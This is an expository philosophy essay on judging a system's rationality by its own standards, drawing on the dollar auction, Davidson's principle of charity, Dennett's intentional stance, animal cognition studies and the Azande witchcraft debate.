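# Judging Another System's Rationality by Its Own Standards

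## What it means to be rational by one's own standards

To call a belief, choice or behaviour rational is to say that it meets some norm. Melis and Monsó (2023) observe in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that all notions of rationality share this idea, but people disagree about which norm applies. A judgement of rationality therefore involves a system (a person, a community, an animal or a machine), an observer who describes and judges it, and a standard. The observer usually supplies the standard, and also decides what the system knows and wants. A mistake about either can make sensible conduct look foolish. For these reasons, some work in philosophy, biology, economics and psychology proposes that observers judge a system by its own standards, which can mean several things.

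### The dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which both bidders pay but only one gets the prize. Alice and Bob take turns either adding a dollar or quitting. When one quits, the other takes the prize, and neither gets any money back.

Suppose the prize is worth $5, Alice starts, and it is her turn after she and Bob have each put in *n* dollars. If she quits, she ends with −*n*. If she bids once more and Bob then quits, she ends with 5 − (*n* + 1).

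| Each has put in | Alice quits now | Alice bids once more and Bob quits | Her gain from bidding | Alice and Bob together, if she quits now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | +4 | 4 | +5 |
| $3 | −3 | +1 | 4 | −1 |
| $5 | −5 | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| $10 | −10 | −6 | 4 | −15 |
| $20 | −20 | −16 | 4 | −35 |

The gain from bidding is $4 on every line because the money already spent cancels out. As long as Alice expects Bob to quit next, she has the same reason to bid at $20 as she had at the start, and Bob's calculation is the same. An onlooker who reads the last column instead sees two people paying more and more for a $5 prize.

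The computer scientist Pierre Lescanne has written several papers defending the bidders. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2010) call a player rational if they follow a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither could do better by changing plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. When there is no ceiling on the bids, they find two such pairs, in each of which one player always bids and the other always quits. It is not an equilibrium for both players always to quit, because a player whose rival is sure to quit can win a five-dollar prize for one dollar. Lescanne and Perrinel had believed the opposite until they tried and failed to prove it in Coq, a program for building and checking proofs. In the middle of the auction, then, Alice can defensibly quit because she takes Bob's threat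 to go on seriously, or bid because she supposes he is bluffing. If both players suppose a bluff every time, the bidding never ends.

Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, grants that players with a global view would see ruin coming and avoid it. He concludes that an agent can be rational when judged from inside the system and irrational when judged from outside it. In *Bubbles are rational*, Lescanne (2013) therefore asks anyone who calls an agent rational or irrational to say which position they are judging from. He adds that an outsider will struggle to convince the agent that she is mistaken. One of his examples is the libel suit that McDonald's brought against two English activists over a leaflet. The company could not lose in court and so kept arguing for ten years, at an estimated cost of £10 million against the activists' £30,000.

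The theorem proves less than the word "rational" suggests. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, and no equilibrium includes a war in which both sides bid forever. In such a war, Alice follows her plan from one equilibrium while Bob follows his from the other, so each is wrong about the other at every turn. The definition doesn't require Alice to learn from this. *Intelligent escalation and the principle of relativity* (Lescanne, 2015) gives a partial answer using a simpler game, in which a player can always believe that the rival will eventually stop, since no finite run of bids refutes that belief. But a belief that hasn't been refuted may still be unwise to act on.

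In that paper Lescanne also changes his standard for calling a player rational, though the mathematics of escalation is much the same as in the earlier papers. He now calls the escalating players "intelligent" and keeps "rational" for agents who can also reconsider the beliefs they reason from, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. His example is the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who kept buying WorldCom shares from early 2000, when they cost $47, until April 2002, when they cost $5. On Lescanne's reading, Paulos reasoned well from a belief he should have dropped, that the company would recover.

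### Coherence, correspondence and the reach of norms

Psychologists distinguish coherence from correspondence. Coherence is agreement among a system's own beliefs, preferences and choices. Someone who thinks "A and B" is more probable than A alone is incoherent, whatever the facts about A and B. Correspondence is agreement between beliefs or choices and the facts, or success in the system's environment. Alice's bid coheres with her expectation that Bob will quit and her wish for money, but it lacks correspondence because the expectation is false and she loses money.

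The terms "coherence" and "correspondence" come from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who defined both more narrowly than later writers did. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, traces how they spread. Hammond used "coherence" to mean consistency among a person's judgements, and later writers used it to mean conformity with a formal model such as Bayes' theorem. He used "correspondence" to mean empirical accuracy, but it came to include speed, economy of effort and biological fitness. Some researchers hold that preferences have no correspondence criterion, since a preference cannot be true or false. Polonioli replies that they clearly do under the wider meaning, because a preference for one kind of mate over another can be more or less adaptive. He would replace both terms with the questions of whether the organism is following the relevant rule and whether it is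 achieving its goal.

The shift in the meaning of "coherence" deserves the most attention. An observer who points out that two of Alice's beliefs cannot both be true relies on little besides those beliefs, but one who judges her by Bayes' theorem is applying an outside standard and must still explain why she should follow it. The observer also cannot assume that following such a rule leads to success. Polonioli reports that psychologists working with Gerd Gigerenzer have found simple decision methods that violate transitivity (the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) yet are more accurate than methods that obey it.

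Both terms presuppose that norms of rationality apply to the system. A system is irrational if it is subject to these norms and fails them, and arational if it is not subject to them. A guest at the wedding whose arm jerks up in a spasm may have made a ruinous bid, but there was no reasoning to criticise. Melis and Monsó use cases like this to argue that some definitions of rationality are too broad. A definition that requires only efficient production of an output would let us evaluate a digestive system for its rationality, and one that requires only evolutionary success would make plants rational.

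### Three disciplines, three meanings

Those generous definitions of rationality are in everyday use, and in 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik sorted them by discipline. Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or action rational when the agent reached it through reasons, so the process matters more than the result. Economists call behaviour rational when it consistently maximises some expected utility, regardless of what that utility is or the mental process behind it. Biologists call behaviour rational when it promotes fitness.

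An addict who arranges each day to take in as much of a drug as possible is acting rationally in the economists' sense. Melis and Monsó count this as an objection to that sense, which they think needs a theory of which utilities deserve maximising. In the biologists' sense, the behaviour is irrational if the drug shortens the addict's life and leaves the addict with fewer offspring. In the philosophers' sense, its rationality depends on how the addict came to act this way, whether by weighing the matter up or by giving in to a craving against a settled judgement.

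Animals, too, can be rational in the economists' sense but not the biologists', or the reverse. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, report that conforming to the economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be adaptive. They are commenting on work in which Kacelnik and two colleagues describe animals that sensibly try out options that yield less energy in the short term than the best one available. Starlings are rational in both senses, since they walk to food that is very close and otherwise fly, which roughly maximises their net energy. The energy figures have no bearing on whether a starling has *reasons* for walking.

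### Whose standard is "its own"?

Whichever discipline we choose, judging a system by its own standards can mean at least three things. The auction shows how they differ.

An endorsed standard is a rule that the system, or its community, accepts as binding on its reasoning. Suppose Alice entered the auction having resolved never to pay more for a thing than it is worth. Lescanne notes that bidders in these auctions do end up paying more than they meant to. Alice broke her own rule at her sixth dollar, and she may well admit it the next morning. If her only rule had been "from here on, take whichever option looks better", she would not have broken it. To apply this standard, an observer therefore has to find out which rules Alice really holds, and what she would say if two of them conflicted.

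A fitted standard is the best reasoning or behaviour possible given the system's information and limits. Alice doesn't know when Bob will quit, but she can count how many of her bids he has answered. Let *p* be the chance that Bob quits next. If she bids once more and then gives up, her expected payoff is 5*p* − (*n* + 1), compared with −*n* for quitting now, so the bid is worth making when *p* is above 1/5. One simple way to estimate *p* is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first success after *k* failures at 1/(*k* + 2). This gives 1/2 before Bob has answered any bid and exactly 1/5 after he has answered three. On these assumptions, Alice should make her first three bids, can expect neither gain nor loss from the fourth, and should make no more after that.

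The numbers would change with another estimate, and they would change more if the observer thought Alice was more limited. If she cannot do arithmetic late at a wedding, for example, her best available policy may be a spending cap set beforehand. Computer scientists have a more exact version of this standard, called bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine could run.

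An attributed standard consists of the beliefs and goals that an observer assigns to the system and then judges it by. The same bids by Alice can therefore be rational or irrational, depending on what the observer assigns to her. If the observer assumes that she believes Bob is about to quit and wants to keep as much money as she can, her thirteenth and thirtieth bids are both rational. If the observer assumes instead that she believes he will never quit, both bids are irrational, unless the observer also decides that she really wants to beat Bob at any price.

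The three readings already differ at the fifth dollar. The bid is permissible under Alice's rule about never overpaying, unwise given the estimate from Bob's record, and wise given the belief that he is about to quit.

Lescanne defends real bidders by attributing reasoning to them, without having asked anyone what they expected. He starts from experiments in which people carried the bidding very far, and proposes that they took the game to have no end and reasoned about it correctly without knowing that they did. He may be right, but he describes the wedding guests as having a different motive, which is that they have invested so much that they will not leave without the garter. His proof cannot use this motive, because money already spent drops out of the calculation. If the guests bid for that reason, the proof supplies a good reason for bidding but not the one they acted on, so they would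 pass the economists' test of rationality but not the philosophers'.

### Different information and different norms

When a system's judgment of its own rationality conflicts with an outside observer's, the two may be applying the same rule to different inputs (relativity of information) or applying different rules (relativity of norms).

In the auction, changing a single input can change which choice is rational. Suppose Alice bids first and both players know that neither can put in more than $3. Bob then has the last possible bid, and he will make it, because spending a third dollar to win $5 is better than losing the two he has already put in. Alice can foresee this, so she should not make a third bid. Her second bid would then be wasted too, since Bob would answer it and she would stop, and the same is true of her first, so she should never start. This reasoning adds a spending limit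 but keeps Lescanne's rule that no player should be able to do better by changing plan at any point. Lescanne and Perrinel point out that earlier writers who judged the bidders irrational had assumed this kind of limit. More generally, Lescanne concludes that escalation is irrational in a world of finite resources and rational in a world of infinite ones. What an organism can perceive may restrict its inputs in a similar way. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "umwelt" for the world as one kind of organism can perceive it and act in it.

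Lescanne illustrates the relativity of norms with a puzzle from Stanovich. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that there is no way to tell. Stanovich counts this as an error, because the answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Lescanne replies that this argument relies on the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, which intuitionistic logic does not accept in general. Intuitionists require a proof that something exists to produce an example, and here nobody can say which pair of people is the example. On Lescanne's account, the majority have the same facts as Stanovich but reason by a different, consistent logic.

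Intuitionist logic is a doubtful defence of the majority's answer. Intuitionists accept excluded middle for questions that a definite procedure can settle, and checking the marriage register would show whether Anne is married. Stanovich also reports that most people can work through the cases once told they need to, which suggests that they had skipped a step they would accept. The puzzle still shows what a real difference of norms would require. Two people would have to agree on every fact, reason without error, and reach different answers.

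Lescanne is inclined to put the auction under this heading as well, because his proof needs coinduction, a method for reasoning about infinite objects, which the earlier writers didn't use. That seems wrong, because coinduction is ordinary mathematics that those writers could check and accept. They actually disagree with him about whether the bidders' money runs out.

Differences of aim are harder to classify. An economist treats the addict's craving as one more input to a rule that everybody shares. Melis and Monsó hold that only some utilities deserve maximising. On this view, a norm governs the choice of aims, and both the addict and the economist have left it out.

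## Why interpreting a system requires finding some rationality in it

Every judgment of Alice's bids depended on what the observer thought Alice believed and wanted. Outside a textbook, the observer has to infer those beliefs and desires from what Alice says and does. Two American philosophers, W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, argued that this requires assuming Alice is largely rational. If they are right, an observer who finds no coherence at all in a system has no grounds for saying that it believes anything.

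### From radical translation to radical interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a remote people without a dictionary, an interpreter or knowledge of any related language. He calls this radical translation. Siantonas (2023) sets out the steps in a doctoral thesis on charity in interpretation. The linguist starts with whole sentences that people accept or reject depending on what is in front of them. If they accept "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise, she pairs it with "There's a rabbit".

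Next the linguist looks for logical words. She translates a word as "not" if adding it to a sentence people accept always makes them reject it, and as "and" if people accept the joined sentence only when they accept both halves. This method more or less guarantees that the speakers will respect elementary logic. Quine defends it on grounds of probability: "One's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." Siantonas likens this to David Hume's argument that false testimony is always likelier than the miracle it reports. Linguists often misunderstand logical words, so a mistranslation is far more likely than a whole people affirming plain contradictions.

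Quine also thought that the evidence would fit many different translations. The linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and still fit everything the speakers say and do, as long as she adjusted her translation of "is the same as".

Davidson's version, which he called radical interpretation, dates from 1973. He asked what an interpreter would have to know to understand a stranger, and answered that it would be enough to know a theory giving the conditions under which each sentence of the stranger's language is true. For a German speaker, one line of the theory would be that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the stranger holds true on various occasions. The interpreter can often tell that the stranger holds a sentence true before knowing what it means.

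Which sentences a stranger holds true depends on both what her words mean and what she believes. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, calls this the entanglement of meanings with beliefs and treats it as the central problem of interpretation. Someone who knew either her meanings or her beliefs could work out the other, but the interpreter starts with neither. Davidson's solution is to hold belief roughly fixed. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right about her surroundings, uses that assumption to work out what her words mean, and then looks for her mistakes.

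### Four remarks about the weather

Suppose the interpreter can tell when a speaker, Ilse, is sincerely affirming something, and he hears her say "Tok" on some occasions and "Ma tok" on others. She never accepts both at once, so he follows Quine and takes "ma" to mean "not". He then tests three possible meanings of "tok" against four occasions.

| Occasion | Ilse affirms | If "tok" means "it is raining" | If "tok" means "it is dry" | If "tok" means "water is falling in front of me" |
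|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out in the rain | Tok | right | wrong | right |
| Out on a dry day | Ma tok | right | wrong | right |
| Dry day, indoors, at a window that someone out of sight is hosing | Tok | wrong | right | right |
| Dry day, facing a fountain | Ma tok | right | wrong | wrong |

If "tok" means "it is dry", Ilse is wrong about the weather whenever she is outside. Her remarks alone can't rule out this translation, because an interpreter can keep any odd translation by attributing odd beliefs to her that fit it. The interpreter rejects this one because he assumes that she is mostly right.

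The other two meanings tie, each making Ilse right three times out of four. He therefore has to ask which mistake she is more likely to have made. Anyone could mistake hose water on a window for rain, but it is hard to see how someone facing a fountain could think no water was falling. So "tok" means "it is raining", and Ilse was wrong at the window. Siantonas notes that Davidson made a similar adjustment, moving from "maximizing" agreement with the speaker to "optimizing" it, which also takes into account how likely different mistakes are.

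The interpreter could identify Ilse's mistake at the window only because of the other three occasions. From the occasion at the window alone, he could equally have concluded that she was right about some falling water.

### The argument for charity

The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter must find the interpreted largely consistent and largely right. So far it is only advice about method. Davidson drew a stronger conclusion, that a creature without enough coherence has no beliefs for anyone to find. His argument goes roughly like this:

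1. What makes a state the belief that it is raining, and not some other belief, is its relations to other beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions.
2. Some of those relations are rational. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to conclude that the washing is getting wet, tends not to believe that it is dry, and brings the washing in if she wants it dry.
3. So if a system's states had no rational relations to one another, nothing would make any of them the belief that it is raining.

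Holism is the idea that attitudes get their identity from their relations to one another. An example from Siantonas illustrates Davidson's case for it. If someone says there is milk in the fridge, the hearer has little reason to think she is talking about milk or a fridge unless he can assume she believes that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold and that milk keeps better cold.

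Causal theories of content are the main alternative. On the simplest of them, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it, whatever else the thinker believes. A system could then have a single belief and no coherence. Such theories have trouble explaining error. If a fox at dusk also causes the thought, something has to make this a mistake about dogs rather than a correct thought about dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk. The interpreter at Ilse's window faced the same problem. Siantonas treats the causal link as one of many factors that favour an interpretation. That seems about right for "dog", but it is hard to see how a causal link alone could determine the content of the belief that milk keeps better cold.

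Holism can also demand too much. Davidson suggested that nobody has ever believed the earth is flat, since people so wrong about the earth might not have been thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who did believe it, and that the belief was not especially unreasonable before anyone had compared the stars seen from distant places. People can apparently be very wrong about a thing and still be thinking about it, as long as they handle their evidence sensibly. This makes good reasoning more important than truth and weakens the "largely right" half of the principle.

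A system might also have beliefs that no interpreter could identify. The philosopher Colin McGinn concluded that nobody could interpret a person who systematically distrusts their own senses, but that such a person might still exist. Davidson's followers deny this possibility, holding that there are no facts about belief beyond the best interpretation. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* attributes a version of this view to Davidson. On that version, if several theories make equally good sense of what someone does, there is no fact about which is correct, and more evidence wouldn't help. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's stronger claim that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, though we can hardly do without talking about them.

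Someone who thinks beliefs are brain states to be discovered has no reason to accept this. Even on that view, the argument limits what an observer can report. She can't describe a system's beliefs in detail and also call them entirely incoherent, because she identified them by how they cohere.

Even with every premise granted, the conclusion is modest. A system with beliefs must have some coherence somewhere, but it needn't obey any particular rule, and any given belief may be foolish. Alice could break half the axioms of decision theory and still be easy to interpret. The norms, moreover, are the interpreter's own. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* puts this in a parenthesis: the subject has to come out rational "according to the interpreter". Charity therefore produces an attributed standard. An interpreter who set out to find Ilse reasonable by his lights, and did, has not learned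 that she accepts his rules. (Davidson used related reasoning to attack the idea of wholly alien conceptual schemes, which is a further step.)

### Charity and humanity

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, under which we attribute to others the attitudes we would have in their circumstances. He thought that we translate people mainly to predict what they will do, and that our best model for this is how our own beliefs and desires fit together.

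In Grandy's test case, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. An interpreter who wants to make as many of Paul's sentences true as possible will take him to mean the man in the garden, and to believe something true. If she instead asks what she would have been thinking in Paul's place, she will take him to be mistaken about the man in front of him.

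The second interpreter is surely right, since Paul has never had any contact with the man in the garden. But the case only refutes a principle of charity that considers nothing except how many of a speaker's beliefs come out true. Siantonas doubts that Quine, whom Grandy was criticising, ever held such a view. And once Davidson allows for likely mistakes, he can attribute the same false belief to Paul that Grandy does.

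The two principles differ more sharply in the case of a brain in a vat. McGinn imagines one that is stimulated only by electrodes and announces "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode delivers a certain voltage. As McGinn reads Davidson, the sentence is true in whatever conditions the brain regularly holds it true, so the brain is correctly reporting a voltage. McGinn thinks the brain believes there is something red in front of it, as an ordinary person in the same brain state would, and is mistaken. The principle of humanity gives McGinn's answer, because we would believe we were seeing something red if someone did this to us.

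The principle of humanity allows for error in this way, but it also makes the observer the standard for judging others. Grandy accepted that a translation is useless if it attributes attitudes to people that are too bizarre for us to follow. Siantonas illustrates this with a man who wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. Nobody could predict what he will do next, but that doesn't show that he lacks these attitudes. An animal with different senses and needs from ours may also have attitudes that we wouldn't have in any situation we can imagine.

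### The intentional stance

Dennett came to similar ideas through machines. He first described what he calls an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and one of his favourite examples is a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance) or from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), but it is usually easiest to ask what a good player would do (the intentional stance). In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the procedure as treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In a typical chess position, this narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

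His rule for beliefs is to assume that a system believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special history, such as a lie from a trusted friend. This rule leads to Grandy's conclusion about Paul. Paul's experience gave him no way to know about the man in the garden, and we can easily supply a history for a mistake about the man in front of him.

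For Dennett, anything is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour in this way. He raises the objection that a lectern might then count as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. How much such restrictions rule out is a question for formal versions of the stance.

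Dennett argues that even on this view, what a system believes doesn't depend on who is interpreting it. He imagines Martians who can predict every physical movement on Wall Street from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he dials in an order for 500 shares. If they don't see him as placing an order, they miss the fact that he could have placed it through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not the Martians notice it.

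Under Grandy's principle of humanity, an interpreter starts by using herself as a model of the system. Under Dennett's intentional stance, she instead starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and then assumes less rationality as needed.

### Stich's objection

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) describes a boy at a lemonade stall who gives a customer two cents too little change. Stich points out that we assume the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. An ideally rational system is never bad at sums, so if "belief" meant what Dennett's ideal requires, we couldn't describe the boy's mistake, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning couldn't state their results.

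Stich also tells a story about two employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that every engineer in his field recognises as a danger sign, but the theorem needed to derive it was unknown until a Cambridge professor proved it six months later. Otto, a more junior employee, had to memorise a list of emergency instructions, including one to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says that he had memorised the list, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

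Oscar and Otto both failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. We excuse Oscar but suspect Otto of hiding something, and Stich thinks this is because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. He concludes that when we attribute beliefs, we measure people "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". This view is close to Grandy's principle, and it predicts that we will easily understand familiar kinds of irrationality but be baffled by unfamiliar ones.

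Dennett has two lines of reply, which Stich calls hard and soft. The hard line is that confused beliefs have no coherent description in terms of belief and desire. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that even in mild cases of contradiction or self-deception there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, although when and why this happens is an objective matter. Suppose the lemonade costs ten cents and the boy gives thirteen cents in change from a quarter. He might think that 25 − 10 = 13, or that the coins in his hand add up to 15, but if he was in a hurry, perhaps he believed neither.

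The soft line is that we learn from experience how people fall short, and add this knowledge to a framework that remains an ideal. Dennett was uneasy about going further and building a permitted amount of error into the concept of belief. He compared doing so to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

Stich is right that we correctly report that the boy meant to give the right change and got it wrong, even though his exact thought may be indefinite. Still, the example fits the modest version of charity quite well. To call the mistake a slip in arithmetic, the customer has to assume that the boy knows what a quarter is worth, understands what change is and wants to hand over the right amount. Stich himself accepts that we can no longer say what people believe once they become irrational enough. He thinks this is because they have become too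 unlike us, not because they have moved too far from an ideal.

That explanation should worry an observer of an unfamiliar system, because her failure to make sense of the system may reflect only how different it is from her. Dennett's alternative is to ask what the system *ought* to believe, but this is no safer unless someone can say what it ought to believe. Stich asks what a frog ought to believe when a fly passes. The answer could be that there is an insect to the right, that there is food there, or only that a flick of the tongue will bring something tasty. Evolution doesn't supply the answer, since natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that has once fallen ill after eating something may do well to treat every similar food as poison, even if most of those foods are harmless.

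### How little rationality is enough

Dennett's chess analogy suggests that there is no principled place to stop between perfect rationality and none. Christopher Cherniak proposed such a place in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), starting from the fact that no finite reasoner can be perfectly rational. Using a truth table to check the consistency of a set of beliefs built from 100 independent statements would take 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰. A machine that checked a trillion lines a second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Shortcuts exist for many cases, but perfect consistency is too much to require of anyone as a condition of having beliefs.

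Cherniak requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given her beliefs and desires. No particular inference is required. Which ones we can expect depends on how hard they are for that kind of creature and which beliefs it has in mind at the same time. Someone may hold two incompatible beliefs for years because she never thinks of them together. Oscar easily meets this condition. Otto also meets it if his lapse was rare, but someone who had such lapses about everything would not.

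There is no exact amount of rationality that a system must have to have beliefs, just as there is no exact number of hairs that makes a man bald. This vagueness isn't a serious flaw, but it limits what an observer can do with the requirement. Alice must be minimally rational to have beliefs, but it doesn't follow that she should have drawn any particular conclusion. To criticise her for a particular lapse, the observer needs another standard, such as a rule she endorses or the best that someone with her limits could do.

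In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti uses clinical cases to argue that a state need not be rational to count as a belief. A man with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife. His claim clashes with much else that he believes, no evidence changes his mind, and he may make no effort to find the missing woman. Some philosophers conclude that he doesn't really believe it. Bortolotti replies that ordinary beliefs fail the same tests. Prejudices resist evidence, and people often fail to act on what they profess. She sees the difference between such beliefs and delusions as one of degree.

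After this, it is hard to maintain that each belief has to be rational on its own. The case for requiring some rationality in the background is stronger. The man knows what a wife is and what an impostor is, and he can see that if this woman is an impostor, his wife must be somewhere else. If he made no inferences of that kind, his doctor couldn't say what the delusion was about.

But irrational connections can also help an observer identify a belief. A mother may believe her son is innocent because she badly wants him to be. Her wish is no evidence of his innocence, yet we understand her belief immediately, and could have predicted it, because we know how wishful thinking works. Interpreters rely on knowing how minds commonly go wrong as well as how they ought to work, which is why the second premise of the argument for charity needs the word "some".

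### Reasons that hold in one context only

The discussion so far has treated a system's attitudes as a single network. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal's reasons may form separate clusters, which she calls "islands of practical rationality".

One of her examples is an experiment by Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee named Sheba. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimp got that dish, and Sheba got the dish she hadn't pointed to. She pointed to the fuller dish at a rate well above chance, and so kept getting fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals from 1 to 4, which Sheba had already learned to use. Without further training, Sheba began pointing to the smaller number and collecting the larger reward. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba pointed to the larger amount again.

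An interpreter will struggle to attribute one consistent set of beliefs to Sheba. With numerals, she acts as if she knows that pointing to the larger amount gets her fewer sweets, but when she can see the sweets, she acts as if she doesn't. Hurley suggests that the numerals let Sheba use a reason that she couldn't use when she was looking at food.

Rats present the same difficulty. They press a lever less once it stops producing food, but they keep approaching the place where food normally arrives even when approaching prevents its delivery. If an experimenter then makes sugar unpleasant by pairing it with nausea, the rats immediately approach less but keep pressing the lever until they have had the sugar again. An observer could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a rat still wanted the sugar, depending on whether they looked at its approach or its lever pressing.

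Hurley keeps part of holism. She agrees that to act for a reason, an animal must be able to recombine ends and means, trying different means to one end or using one means for different ends. But she denies that it must also be able to carry an inference from one subject to any other. She raises the possibility that a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C could work out that A outranks C, yet be unable to make the parallel inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. If animals are like this, an interpreter should look for coherence within each context, and a clash between two contexts is not enough to show that the interpreter has misread the animal.

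A rival explanation of Sheba's choices is that she understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Boysen's group later tested five chimps with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. If the pull of food were the whole problem, the problem should have been worst here, because only the sweets had any pull. Three of the chimps did as well as they had with numerals alone. Of the other two, one favoured the sweets regardless of number and one favoured the numerals. Hurley thinks this supports her account, but the sample is very small, and she says her argument doesn't depend on how the experiments turn out.

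Whether Sheba is irrational depends on whether she has a reason not to point while the sweets are in front of her. If she knows that pointing will get her fewer sweets and can't hold back, she is failing a norm that applies to her, and is irrational. If she has no such reason in that setting, she is arational there and rational in the other setting.

Even with a perfect record of an animal's behaviour, we might not be able to tell whether it is making a mistake or following a different rule. An animal that makes transitive inferences only about rank could be failing to follow the general rule, or correctly following a narrower rule that covers only rank. Hurley thinks that nothing inside the animal settles this by itself, and that its environment and evolutionary history also matter because they give its abilities a function that it can fail to fulfil. She admits she has no conclusive argument,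 and adds that the same problem arises for humans, who have language and general concepts to help them.

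## Whether there could be alternative standards of reasoning

An animal that seems to break a general rule may be following a narrower one, and its behaviour alone may not show which. The same doubt arises about people, although an observer can ask them. Philosophers have argued for decades over the Azande, a people of central Africa who told the English anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard things about witchcraft that seemed to him to imply a contradiction. They followed his reasoning when he explained it, but the apparent contradiction didn't bother them. Some readers have concluded that the Azande reasoned badly, and others that they reasoned by a different standard.

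### Inherited witchcraft and the poison oracle

The Azande explained misfortune by witchcraft as well as by ordinary causes. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, gives the example of a granary that falls on a man after termites have eaten away its supports. The Azande knew about the termites, and used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell when this particular man was underneath. They blamed incompetence for mistakes that more skill would have prevented, and did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery.

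The trouble came from the belief that witches have a special substance in their bodies, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument that seems to follow:

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. A clan is a group of people related through the male line.
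4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. So every man in the clan is a witch.

In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), Evans-Pritchard described an argument that one proven witch in each clan would be enough to make every Zande man a witch. He wrote that the Azande "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". They were sure that many men were not witches, because they sometimes examined the dead for witchcraft substance and found none. In practice, they treated only a witch's close relatives on the father's side as witches.

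To find out who was harming them, the Azande consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. A verdict needed two tests with opposite results, so if the first bird died, a second had to survive, and vice versa. Suppose the poison kills four birds in five, whatever the question. Both birds will die in 64% of consultations and both will survive in 4%, and these consultations don't count. The remaining 32% are split equally between those where only the first bird dies and those where only the second does, so a strong batch of poison doesn't favour either answer. On these assumptions the oracle is no more accurate than tossing a coin, but its designers plainly regarded a contradictory verdict as a fault.

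The Azande did not regard a false prediction as a reason to give up oracles. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's explanation that they accounted for the failure of one mystical notion by appealing to another, such as sorcery or a broken taboo. Evans-Pritchard lived by the oracle himself during his fieldwork, and Dennis and Rooke's *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion* quotes his remark that he found it as satisfactory a way of running his household as any other he knew.

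The system of vengeance contained a further contradiction. The Azande blamed practically every death on a witch, and the dead man's family used magic to kill the witch responsible. But the witch's family then treated his death as another witch's work and avenged it in turn. Because families kept the names of their victims secret, hardly anyone could see that the same death counted both as a punishment and as a murder. The princes could, since their own oracles confirmed each act of vengeance. French quotes Evans-Pritchard, who asked Prince Gangura about it. The prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

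### Winch's objection

Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande were capable of logic, but he distinguished between being logical and being scientific. A potter who suspects that grit broke his pot, and checks, is being both. A sick man who believes that witches cause illness and asks an oracle which witch is responsible is being logical but not scientific, because he starts from a false belief.

The British philosopher Peter Winch thought even this comparison misrepresented what the Azande were doing. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), he argued that they used their ideas about witchcraft to deal with problems such as an illness or a quarrel, not as a theory to explain the world as science does. A theorist has to care about everything a theory implies, but someone using ideas in this way does not. Winch concluded that it was the European, "pressing Zande thought where it would not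 naturally go", who had misunderstood.

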